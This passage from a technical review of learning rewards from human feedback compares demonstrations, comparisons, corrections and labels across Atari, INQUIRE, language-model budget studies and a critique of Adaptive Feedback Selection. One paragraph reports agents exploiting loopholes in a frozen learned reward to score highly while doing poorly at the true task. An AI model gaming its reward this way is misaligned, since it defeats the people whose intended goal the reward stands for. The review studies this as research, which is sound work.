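Demonstrations made the biggest difference in the other three games, which are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, but with demonstrations they scored 3,000 and 52,000 respectively. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations, and the agent reached 35,000 when it had demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

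Here, unlike in DemPref, the purpose of demonstrations is to bring the agent to parts of the game it would never find by random play, so that the annotator has something worth comparing. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent soon drove better than the expert, and imitating the expert held it back.

Comparisons also had to continue throughout training. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward function and trained a new agent on it, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye exploited loopholes that earned a high learned reward but a poor true score. Such exploits didn't last when an annotator kept comparing clips during training.

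Real annotators did about as well as the script in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their ideas about good play also differed from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive.

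### Letting the learner pick the order

Palan and Ibarz both fixed the order by hand. Jeon and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether a learner free to choose would arrive at the same order. The learner had to work out how much a person values each of three colours in a 25 × 25 grid, and it could ask for 10 pieces of feedback, each either a demonstration or a comparison. Averaged over 50 true reward functions, demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons were better later. Using both led to lower final regret (the true reward lost by acting on what the learner had learned) than demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer queries than comparisons alone.

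A likely reason for switching from demonstrations to comparisons is that a demonstration only shows that one path is better than all the others. Once the remaining reward functions all rank the same path highest, demonstrating it again adds no information, but a comparison between two mediocre paths can still distinguish between those reward functions.

The set-up favoured demonstrations, though. The learner picked whichever request was predicted to leave the smallest feasible reward region, instead of using information gain. It judged a demonstration by the average size of the remaining region and a comparison by the worst case, which is never smaller than the average. The simulated person made no mistakes, and a demonstration counted as one query, just like a comparison.

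### The same order in language models

Developers of language models commonly use this order too. They first train the model to reproduce good answers, which serve as demonstrations. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). They then train the model on preferences between pairs of answers, for example with DPO.

Demonstrations and comparisons both cost money, so a developer has to decide how to divide the budget between them. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested four tasks (summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and school mathematics) with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. For each budget, they allocated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of it to demonstrations.

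Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a mixture worked better, often one with three comparisons for every demonstration. A good split could help more than extra data. In three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer without showing its working. Even 10,000 comparisons did not teach it to set out its steps in the required format, probably because DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Using less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first changed that starting point and raised performance on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15–20%.

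These splits are based on every example costing the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, they cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. They also varied the price ratio from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the budget on comparisons after some initial SFT still worked better, except when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

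Every mixed run put demonstrations first, so the study doesn't show how well the reverse order would have worked. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

Work from 2026 confirms that mixtures do well, but it doesn't establish one split that is best in every case. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model to predict what proteins do. The model scored 0.947 out of 1 with 20% of the examples used for SFT, 0.771 with RL alone, and lower still with SFT alone. The RL stage doesn't necessarily use human comparisons, so the result is better evidence for starting with demonstrations than for what should follow. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*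 (2026) argues that earlier work describes only a broad trend and doesn't establish whether the best split for a small model carries over to a large one. It also finds that the best split shifts when the two kinds of data differ in price.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) examines how to divide computing time, rather than annotation, between SFT and RL. In its model, a system should spend a larger share of its fine-tuning on RL if it is better pretrained or if its demonstrations contain more errors. For a given pretrained system, though, a bigger fine-tuning budget shifts the best split back towards SFT, the opposite of what Raghavendra and colleagues found for annotation. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule for one kind of budget applies to the other. Developers also can't easily copy the leading laboratories, which, as Raghavendra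 and colleagues note, usually don't disclose what they pay for human annotation.

### Does one order suit everyone?

A fixed order ignores differences between people and tasks. Someone who can barely steer a robot arm may still be good at comparing two videos of it, and it is better to start with comparisons if the demonstrator makes enough errors. A demonstration can also leave out the hazard. If the person's route never goes near a vase, a robot learning about side effects would learn more by asking about the vase directly.

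Ibarz and colleagues ran into this problem when they gradually reduced the influence of the demonstrations during training. Scores rose in Enduro, where the expert was poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on the expert, so no single schedule was best for all the games.

Collecting demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards takes very few demonstrations, which limits the harm that bad ones can do. DemPref uses one. In the Atari games, a fifth of the recorded play (typically a single game) improved scores significantly, and half did about as well as all of it. Language models needed less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations. A low β_D limits the harm further, because comparisons can then easily outweigh a bad demonstration.

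This defence works only if β_D is about right. A learner with an accurate model of the person weights each demonstration correctly, so extra demonstrations can't make its beliefs worse on average. In the arm task, three demonstrations did worse than one, which suggests that the model was inaccurate, either because β_D was too high for such a difficult task or because of the total missing from the formula. To set β_D correctly, a designer has to know how well this person demonstrates this task. A learner with that knowledge could work out whether to ask for a demonstration at all.

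## Asking whichever question is expected to teach the most

Other researchers leave the order of formats open. Before each question, their learner estimates how much it would gain from an answer in each format and asks for the most informative one. Jeon and colleagues give this rule for choosing the format i\*:

i\* = argmax over i of E[ log( p(c_i | r) / ∫ p(c_i | r′) b_t(r′) dr′ ) ]

b_t is the learner's belief about the reward function at step t, and c_i is an answer in format i. The numerator is the chance that a person with reward function r gives that answer, using the format's option set, grounding and β. The denominator averages this chance over every reward function the learner still considers possible, so it is the probability the learner assigns to that answer. E averages the logarithm over reward functions drawn from b_t and the answers that people with those reward functions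 would give.

In the vase comparison, the learner considers both answers equally likely. An answer that fits the person's reward function therefore scores log₂(0.88/0.5) = 0.82 bits, while a mistaken answer misleads the learner and scores log₂(0.12/0.5) = −2.06 bits. Mistakes make up 12% of answers, so the average score is the same 0.47 bits as before.

The rule assumes that β is right for every format and that the person will answer. Jeon and colleagues' simulation used a different rule, so it didn't test this one.

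### How INQUIRE compares formats

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) turned the rule into a working algorithm for four formats. The learner represents its belief as a set of M sampled weight vectors. It generates N paths from the robot's current state by choosing actions at random, then builds every candidate question and answer from those paths.

| Format | Candidate questions | Possible answers | Accepted paths | Rejected paths |
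|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One: show a path from here | Any of the N paths | The path shown | All the others |
| Comparison | Every pair of paths | Either path | The path picked | The other one |
| Correction | Each path | Any of the N paths | The corrected path | The original |
| Yes/no label | Each path | Yes or no | Yes: that path. No: all the others | Yes: all the others. No: that path |

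The last two columns put the formats on one scale. Whatever the format, the chance of an answer under weights w is

P(answer | w) = Σ over accepted paths of e^(β·w·Φ) / Σ over accepted and rejected paths of e^(β·w·Φ)

For yes/no labels, the learner adjusts its calculation by comparing the chance that the person would demonstrate the labeled path with the *average* chance for the other paths, because one path's chance would almost never exceed the sum of thousands of others. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023), a master's thesis by one of INQUIRE's developers, gives the derivation.

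Suppose the room has three paths: the short one, the 8-move detour and a 10-move detour that also misses the vase. With β = 1, a careful person would demonstrate them with probabilities of 11%, 79% and 11%, and an indifferent person with probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Asking for a demonstration provides an average of 0.47 bits of information. If the learner asks for a yes/no label on the short path, the careful person says "yes" 19% of the time and the indifferent person 93%, which provides an average of 0.45 bits. The two formats are nearly equal here because the learner only has to distinguish two reward functions. With many candidates, a demonstration can provide several bits on average, while a yes/no label or a comparison can never provide more than one.

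INQUIRE finds the question in each format that it expects to teach it the most, then asks the best of those. After each answer, it resets each weight vector to a random position and adjusts it to fit all the answers so far. It uses the spread of the resulting vectors to represent the learner's uncertainty, so its estimates of how much each question would teach are only approximate.

### Which formats INQUIRE chose

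Fitzgerald and colleagues ran INQUIRE on four simulated tasks: estimating eight hidden weights directly, controlling a simple linear system, landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza. Each run had 20 questions. They compared INQUIRE with learners that used a single format and with a version of DemPref that took three demonstrations and then chose comparisons by volume removal.

When every format was assumed to take the same effort to answer, INQUIRE began each of the last three tasks with one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, occasionally requesting another demonstration in the spacecraft task. The researchers disabled demonstrations in the weight-estimation task because one would have given away the answer. In that task, INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and comparisons after that.

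Averaged over the tasks, INQUIRE estimated the weights most accurately and earned the most reward. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting state, where a second demonstration would look much like the first. Its win over DemPref doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the format freely, because INQUIRE also used fewer demonstrations and a better rule for choosing comparisons. INQUIRE mostly arrived at the same order as DemPref, which, if anything, supports that order.

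The simulated teacher always gave the best available answer, and the learner used β = 20 for every format. Fitzgerald and colleagues expect real people to make different kinds of mistakes in different formats.

Callaghan's follow-up work is less favourable to free choice among formats. It used the same four formats but varied how the learner and the simulated teacher represented the reward. Each could use weights on features alone, weights plus a target value for each feature, or weights on low, middle and high values, which made nine pairings. In a pizza task with six features, demonstrations alone led to a higher final reward than free choice in six pairings, tied in two and did worse in one. When both sides used target values, demonstrations scored 0.998 and free choice scored 0.926. These results are averages over only 10 sessions and ignore the effort of demonstrating, but they show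 that the question with the highest predicted gain isn't always the most helpful.

The format the learners chose also depended on details unrelated to the person. In the pizza task, learners with target values moved from demonstrations to comparisons, while learners with only weights mostly kept asking for demonstrations. In the spacecraft task, learners almost always asked for demonstrations when they could generate new paths, but chose a wider mix when they had to use a stored set. Callaghan also had 11 people teach the learners, using a stored set of 2,200 paths for the spacecraft. The learner with only weights got worse at landing as it asked more questions. The study had no group that used a single format, so it can't show whether free choice helped.

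### Gain per unit of effort

A demonstration usually takes more effort than a comparison. For example, a demonstration might provide 1.6 bits of information for 8 units of effort, while a comparison provides 0.5 bits for 1 unit.

| | Gain | Effort | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.6 bits | 8 | 0.2 bits |
| Comparison | 0.5 bits | 1 | 0.5 bits |

A learner that ranks questions by expected information gain alone will choose the demonstration, while one that ranks them by gain per unit of effort will choose the comparison. Ranking by gain per unit of effort makes sense if the person's effort limits learning. For the same 8 units of effort, the learner could ask eight comparisons, which would need to average only 0.2 bits each to match the demonstration. But if the person will answer only one question, the demonstration is better.

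Under Bıyık and colleagues' rule, which subtracts effort from information gain, the learner would choose the demonstration here if a unit of effort is worth less than about 0.16 bits. Dividing gain by effort avoids setting that exchange rate, but the ratio doesn't determine when the learner should stop asking.

INQUIRE divides the gain by the *logarithm* of the cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes/no label. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes/no label, but the rule divides its gain by a number only 1.9 times as large. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. In the example above, the rule would pick the comparison if the demonstration cost 16 and the comparison 2, but it would pick the demonstration if they cost 80 and 10, although the ratio is the same. The rule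 also fails when a cost is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

When costs were included, INQUIRE asked for more yes/no labels. It asked for them at the start in the linear system, in the middle of the weight-estimation task and throughout the spacecraft task. On average, INQUIRE learned more accurate weights than the other methods for the same total cost.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used bits of information per second, with answer times measured on real people. The program in the study learned to sort words into positive and negative. The last column below gives the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers.

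| Request | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive (or negative) of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest answers, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. Letting the program choose questions by bits of information per second cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. The answers were simulated from people's ratings of the words, and the program learned a classifier rather than a reward function.

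### Looking only one question ahead

All these rules are *greedy*, meaning they pick the best next question without considering what it would make possible later. Suppose a person cares which side of the vase the robot passes, or which side of the sofa, but not both, and all four possibilities are equally likely. Comparing two equally long paths on either side of the vase reveals which side the person prefers if they care about the vase. If they care about the sofa, they pick at random. That comparison is worth 0.5 bits, and so is the equivalent one for the sofa. A yes/no label on a path that brushes the vase would show which object they care about with only 88% reliability, so it is worth 0.47 bits.

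A greedy learner asks for the two comparisons and gains 1 bit. If it had asked for the label first, it could have followed up with a comparison that was usually about the right object, and gained 0.47 + 0.88 = 1.35 bits.

The usual defence of greedy choice is that planning further ahead takes too much computation. Twenty comparisons have about a million possible sequences of answers, and a full plan needs a next question for each branch. A greedy learner still reconsiders after every answer. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. The theorem requires that answers never hurt on average and that each question's expected benefit shrinks as answers accumulate. Information gain fails the second condition in the example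 because the label makes the next comparison more valuable.

A robot can plan ahead when it knows what work is coming. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot that had to deliver 15 objects of up to nine kinds. The simulation assigned costs of 100 to teaching the robot to handle one kind, 20 to asking where that kind belonged, 10 to each delivery by the robot and 80 to each delivery by the person. If a kind appears only once, teaching, asking and delivery by the robot total 130, so the person should deliver the object. Teaching is better if the kind appears twice, because the total is then 140, compared with 160 for two deliveries by the person.

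The COIL planner makes this calculation over the whole sequence of tasks. Its average cost was 840, against 974 for a learner based on information gain, which asked to be taught every kind. When teaching cost 200, the averages were 1,158 and 1,310, and when it cost 50, the two methods tied. But COIL has to know the list of tasks beforehand, and it learns a few discrete preferences rather than a full reward function.

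### Information that doesn't change behaviour

A learner can also gain a lot of information that makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase is either 4 or 10 points, the penalty for bumping the sofa is either 1 or 3, and avoiding either one takes 2 extra moves. The robot should avoid the vase in both cases, so only the sofa penalty affects what it should do. With β = 1, a comparison between breaking the vase and walking 7 extra moves yields 0.72 bits on average, while one between bumping the sofa and walking 2 extra moves yields only 0.16. A learner that maximizes expected information gain would therefore ask about the vase, even though the answer wouldn't change what the robot should do.

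Ellis and colleagues instead score a question Q by how closely the remaining reward functions would agree after the answer q:

score(Q) = Σ_q E[ P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | Q, w″) ]

The learner draws pairs of reward functions w and w′ from its current belief, and f measures how similar they are in whatever respect the designer cares about. The two probabilities give more weight to pairs in which both functions fit the answer. The result is the expected similarity between two draws from the learner's *updated* belief.

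In the example, let f be 1 if two reward functions lead the robot to take the same path and 0 if they don't. Two randomly drawn reward functions agree 50% of the time, because they may differ about the sofa. The vase question leaves this at 50%, and the sofa question raises it to 61%, so the learner asks about the sofa. Information gain is a special case of the formula, with f set to the log-probability of the weights after the answer.

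Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. One measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers to comparisons, and another measures whether they rank paths alike. The third, EPIC distance, ignores differences between reward functions that never change the best behaviour. They tested all three on synthetic data, on a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, and on judging the quality of Reddit comments. In each test, the learner asked questions in one setting and then used its reward function in another, such as on a different robot arm. The new scores beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%.

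These results are good evidence against using information gain when the robot will work somewhere other than where it learned. They are weaker evidence about how to choose a format, because the simulated people answered only comparisons. The formula would work for any format if there is a model of how people answer in it, but the designer has to supply examples of the situations the robot will face.

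### Starting from a wrong belief

The learner calculates all these scores from its current belief, so a confident mistake can make a useful question look pointless. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the cup away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot may conclude that the distance to the person hardly matters. It then wastes its first comparisons undoing that conclusion.

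Their method uses the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected and resets the robot's belief about those features to "don't know". It keeps what the robot learned about the other relevant features. A language model helps identify irrelevant features, and the method holds their weights near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the neglected features, with no change to the selection rule. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than starting from the uncorrected belief. In a user study, telling people which features to concentrate on when answering also helped.

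## Adding effort and the chance of an answer to the choice

People don't answer every question a robot asks. Someone might answer nine out of ten yes/no questions but give only half of the corrections the robot requests, because a correction means getting up and moving the robot. INQUIRE can account for the effort an answer takes, but it assumes the person will answer. Adaptive feedback selection (AFS), which Anand and colleagues designed to help robots avoid side effects, also accounts for the chance that the person won't answer.

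AFS doesn't use a rationality coefficient or keep a belief over reward functions. It turns each answer into a label for one action in one state: no side effect, mild or severe. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) learns from these labels to predict the missing ones, and its predictions become penalties of 0, −5 and −10. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot picks states to ask about, favouring the kinds of state where its classifier was recently wrong.
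2. It picks one format and uses it for all of those states.
3. If the person answers, it records the labels and retrains the classifier.
4. It subtracts the cost of the request from its budget. It stops when the budget runs out or the classifier fits the labels closely enough.

### The user model

AFS describes the person with three things:

- F, the set of formats the person can use
- ψ(f), the response probability for format f
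- C(f), the query cost, which covers time or mental effort

Before the robot asks anything, either an expert sets all three or the robot learns them from earlier interactions with the person.

The budget falls by C(f) whether or not the person answers, so ψ(f)/C(f) is the number of answers the robot can expect per unit of budget. Suppose a request for yes/no labels uses 1 unit and the person answers 90% of the time, while a request for corrections uses 3 units and the person answers half the time. With 30 units, the robot can expect 27 answered requests for labels or 5 for corrections. AFS subtracts C(f) once per round, however many states the round covers, so the designer has to account for the size of a round when setting C(f).

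### Turning answers into labels

AFS records an acceptable action as having no side effect. It records an unacceptable action as having a severe side effect unless the person says how bad it is. Converting every format into labels lets the classifier learn from all of them, but most of the conversions can produce wrong labels even when the person makes no mistake.

Suppose the robot is on a square where moving left would break a vase on carpet, which is mild damage. The other three moves are safe. The robot's task policy would move it left. The table shows what AFS would record in each format, with the paper's names in brackets where they differ.

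| Format | What the person does | Labels recorded | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary safety label (approval) | Answers "no" to left | Left: severe | Left is only mild |
| Annotated approval | Answers "no" to left and calls it mild | Left: mild | Nothing |
| Correction | Moves the robot up instead | Up: none. Left, right, down: severe | Left is only mild. Right and down are safe |
| Annotated correction | Moves the robot up and calls left mild | Up: none. Left: mild. Right, down: severe | Right and down are safe |
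| Comparison (ranking) | Picks up over right | Up: none. Right: severe | Right is safe |
| Demonstration (demo-action mismatch) | Shows the robot moving up | Left: severe | Left is only mild |

The row for annotated corrections assumes that they treat the remaining moves as plain corrections do.

When two actions are both safe or both unsafe, the person comparing them picks one at random, but AFS still records one as safe and the other as severe. On this square, three of the six possible pairs contain two safe moves, so half of all comparisons would mark a safe move as severe. The random pick does no harm in Jeon and colleagues' choice model, because it is equally likely under every reward function that values the two actions equally and therefore doesn't help the learner choose among those functions.

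After a correction, the robot assumes that every action except the corrected one is unacceptable. The more safe moves there are, the more of them it mislabels. The opposite error occurs when every move does some damage, because the person chooses the least harmful move and AFS records it as harmless. This isn't a rare case, since some damage is always unavoidable in the simulated vase room.

With a demonstration, AFS checks whether the person's action matches the robot's plan. If the robot planned to move right, which is safe, but the person demonstrated up, AFS would mark the robot's move as severe. If the person picks one of the three safe moves at random, AFS marks the robot's safe move as severe two times out of three.

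A robot that learns from binary safety labels misjudges only the severity of harm. But if it believes that breaking any vase loses 10 points, it will break one on a hard floor rather than one on carpet to save a single step.

An early workshop version of the work, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), shows how much information about severity gets lost. Classifiers were trained on one format at a time and graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the mild cases without raising false alarms. Classifiers trained on plain corrections or plain binary labels scored 0 on mild side effects in two vase rooms and a box-pushing task. With annotated corrections, the scores were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.89. Annotated approval also scored 0, and its average scores were all identical to those for plain approval, which is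 odd because the annotation supplies the information that plain approval lacks.

The workshop version also included a format that takes no deliberate effort from the person. The robot checked where the person was looking and marked an action as acceptable if its result lay in that direction, or unacceptable if it lay in the opposite direction. This could cause a serious error if someone worried about a vase stared at it, because the robot would mark moves towards the vase as acceptable.

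Mixing formats can also produce contradictory labels. The same kind of carpet vase is labeled "mild" after an annotated approval and "severe" after a plain one, and nothing in the classifier's training data indicates that the plain label carries no information about severity.

### Choosing where to ask

AFS first groups states by their features, because side effects are usually associated with particular features. In the vase room, the features are whether there is a vase and whether the floor has carpet. The experiments used K-means, a standard grouping algorithm, to make three clusters, enough to separate empty floor, vases on carpet and vases on a hard floor.

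In the first round, every cluster has equal weight. After that, a cluster's weight depends on how wrong the classifier was about the states the robot last asked about there:

IG(k) = average over those states of D_KL(p̂ᵗ ‖ q̂ᵗ⁻¹)

For each state, p̂ᵗ gives the shares of actions now labeled none, mild and severe in the records, and q̂ᵗ⁻¹ gives the shares the classifier predicted before it learned from the latest answers. D_KL again measures how far apart the two are.

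In an example with four actions, Anand and colleagues code no side effect as 0, a mild one as 1 and a severe one as 2. The classifier predicted [0, 0, 0, 0], meaning all four actions were safe. The person then disapproved of one action, which changed the record to [2, 0, 0, 0].

| | None | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shares differ, so the robot gives more weight to the cluster containing this state. Putting the numbers into the formula gives

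0.75 · log(0.75 / 1) + 0.25 · log(0.25 / 0)

which is infinite. The usual remedy is to replace each zero in the prediction with a small number, but the paper doesn't specify one. If the predicted shares become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.60. If they become 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, it is 1.17. An arbitrary choice therefore nearly doubles the result.

Comparing shares also ignores which action is dangerous. Suppose the vase is on the left but the classifier predicts that it is on the right. The record is [2, 0, 0, 0] and the prediction is [0, 2, 0, 0]. Both have one severe action out of four, so the divergence is zero and gives the robot no reason to ask again, even though it would walk into the vase. The formula in the workshop version compared the distributions action by action, so it would have detected this mistake.

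Each cluster's share of the next round's questions is its IG divided by the total IG of all clusters. Suppose the next round covers 10 states, and IG is 0 for empty floor, 0.1 for vases on carpet and 0.3 for vases on a hard floor. The shares are 0%, 25% and 75%. AFS rounds down but takes at least one state from each cluster, so it samples 1, 2 and 7 states at random. The minimum of one lets the robot keep checking clusters where it seems to be right. Any questions left over after rounding go to the cluster with the largest share.

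### Choosing the format

For the states it has sampled, the robot asks in whichever format has the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

Here t is the round number, n_f is the number of times the person has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V_f measures how far the classifier's predictions were from the recorded labels after it last trained on answers in format f, so a lower V_f raises the score.

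The left-hand term is larger for formats that yield many answers per unit of budget and that the classifier fits well. The square root is an exploration bonus for formats the person has rarely answered. Algorithms for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines, use similar bonuses.

Suppose the robot is in round 10, and the person has given five rounds of binary safety labels and one of corrections.

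| | ψ | C | V | n | Left-hand term | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary safety label | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.68 | 2.93 |
| Correction | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 3.18 |

The robot asks for corrections, mostly because it has received so few. If the person gives them and V stays the same, the score for corrections falls to 2.76 in round 11. Binary labels then score 2.94, so the robot asks for labels again.

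If the person ignores the request, V and n don't change. The score for corrections rises slightly to 3.22 because t has increased, and the robot asks for corrections again. The bonus depends on the number of answers received, so an ignored request never makes a format less attractive. The problem is worst for a format the person has never answered, because n is then 0 and dividing by the tiny ε makes the bonus very large. If the person answers such requests 10% of the time and each request takes 3 units of effort, getting one answer will take 30 units on average. Counting requests instead of answers would prevent this.

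The choice also depends on the units of cost. Dividing both costs in the table by 10 raises the score for binary labels to 23.2 and for corrections to 18.2, so the robot would choose labels. The person is the same, but the bonus now matters much less. In the workshop version's simulations, costs ran from 5 to 9 and no format had a ψ/C above 0.12. With ratios that low, the bonus tends to decide the choice unless V is small. For a format with five answers in round 10, the left-hand term outweighs the bonus only if V is below about 0.18.

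Anand and colleagues motivate AFS with a person who will give a household robot detailed corrections near a fragile vase but only quick approvals during routine movement. The algorithm only partly handles this case. ψ, C and V are the same for every state. The robot can change format from round to round, but it uses one format within a round, and every round includes at least one state from each cluster. It therefore can't ask for corrections beside the vase and labels on the empty floor in the same round.

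### What V measures

When the person answers in format f, AFS sets

V_f = average over the sampled states of D_KL(p̂ᵗ ‖ q̂ᵗ)

V_f is the divergence used to weight clusters, except that q̂ᵗ comes from the *retrained* classifier. It therefore measures the disagreement that remains after the robot has learned from the answers.

In the workshop version, Anand and Saisubramanian define the information gain of a format as the inverse of this divergence, so dividing by V_f is the same as multiplying by the gain. This explains why V_f is in the denominator. The journal version keeps the formula but calls V_f itself the information gain. Under that definition, the robot would avoid the most informative formats, so the workshop definition makes more sense.

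Even under that definition, a low V_f doesn't show that the robot learned anything. Here are three possible rounds, with made-up divergences.

| The person's answers | Divergence before training | Divergence after training (V_f) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the classifier's predictions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise the classifier, which learns them fully | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Surprise the classifier, which learns them partly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

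AFS doesn't distinguish a round that taught the robot nothing from one that taught it a great deal, because V_f is 0 in both. It also ranks the useless round above one in which the classifier learned part of something new. For example, if the person keeps confirming that empty floor is safe, V_f will be excellent, although the expected information gain of such questions is close to zero.

Anand and colleagues recognise this problem when they explain how AFS picks states. They reject the divergence from the retrained classifier because it only measures how well the robot learned from the latest answers and doesn't show where its earlier predictions were wrong. The same objection applies to using it to choose formats. The reduction in the last column of the table would be a better measure. It would need no extra questions, because the robot can compare the same answers with its classifier before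 and after training.

V_f also can't detect errors in the labels, because it compares the classifier with the records and not with what the person thinks. A format that makes the same mistake every time can do very well. Binary safety labels mark every broken vase as severe, which may be easier for a classifier to learn than the true pattern of mild and severe damage. V_f may therefore favour binary labels even though they hide the difference between mild and severe damage.

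Each new V_f replaces the old one, so a single unusual round determines a format's value until the person next answers in that format. The value can also go out of date, because the robot doesn't recalculate it when answers in other formats change the classifier.

Both versions set V_f to 0 at the start, so the left-hand term divides by zero. The ε in the formula prevents division by zero only in the bonus. If a programmer also adds a small constant to V_f, untried formats get huge scores and the robot begins by trying them in order of ψ/C, which is sensible. But V_f also returns to 0 whenever the classifier reproduces a format's latest labels perfectly. That makes the format's score huge, so the robot may keep using it even though it has nothing left to learn from it. This could easily happen in the vase room, where the classifier works with only two yes/no features.

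### Retraining and stopping

After each answer, AFS retrains a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It tries random settings for the forest and keeps those with the lowest mean squared error on data held back from training. With labels coded as 0, 1 and 2, mistaking a severe side effect for none counts four times as much as mistaking it for a mild one. The robot then adds penalties based on the forest's predictions to its task reward and computes a new policy.

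The robot can stop before its budget runs out if the divergence between the recorded labels and the retrained classifier's predictions is at most δ in every state. The designer chooses δ, and a smaller value means more questions but a closer fit. The loop printed in the journal version is wrong because the robot continues while it has budget left *or* the divergence is within δ, so it would never stop early and could continue after its budget runs out. According to the accompanying text, the questions should end when the budget runs out or the fit is close enough.

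This stopping rule has the same weakness as V_f because it checks only whether the classifier agrees with the records, which may be wrong or cover very little. It therefore matters how the robot fills in the records before anyone has answered. In the workshop version, the records and the predictions both start with every action marked safe, so they agree perfectly and the rule would end the process before the first question.

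The journal version sets the initial recorded labels at random, which avoids this but adds noise. On average, two-thirds of the actions that nobody has asked about would carry a mild or severe label. The paper's own example doesn't follow this rule, because its record of [2, 0, 0, 0] counts the three actions nobody has asked about as safe, as in the workshop version.

### What AFS assumes

AFS includes the probability that a person will respond, but it assumes that any answer is immediate and accurate. In the choice model, a low β makes the learner give less weight to feedback from an unreliable format. AFS has no equivalent, so a wrong label from a distracted person counts as much as a correct one.

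The simulations don't test this assumption. The simulated person demonstrates only safe actions, favouring those that lead to more reward later. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that biased feedback can misguide the robot and cause side effects, but leave the problem to future work.

AFS also treats ψ as the same at all times and in all states. But a person may stop answering as they get tired, and they may be more willing to get up for a robot heading towards a vase than for one crossing an empty floor. The researchers call the assumption pragmatic because accurate response probabilities for every state would be hard to get. It hinders the robot's learning most when people are most willing to answer near hazards, because the robot has the most to learn there.

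Silence is especially ambiguous with corrections, because people don't intervene when they are happy with the robot's behaviour or when they have left the room. Unless the robot can tell whether someone is watching, it may treat a person's absence as approval.

The robot must also be able to perceive whatever makes an action harmful. The classifier in the vase room can learn about vases and carpets because the designer included both as features. It couldn't learn that the person minds scratches on the sofa if no feature described the sofa, however many questions the robot asked. AFS also considers only immediate side effects. A robot that leaves a puddle would get no penalty for someone slipping on it an hour later, unless the person had already labelled the spill as harmful.

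Finally, AFS needs a discrete set of states. In a test with a physical robot arm, the researchers marked a grid on the table with tape and treated each cell as a position. Without a grid, the robot would have to find the important states and estimate divergences in a space with many continuous dimensions. Asking the person would also be harder, because AFS is built around single states, and Anand and colleagues note that feedback on whole paths is easier to collect in continuous settings.

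## How much each format can reveal about the reward

AFS assumes that every answer is accurate. If we assume the same for all the formats, the first point of dispute is geometric, namely which format rules out the most reward functions.

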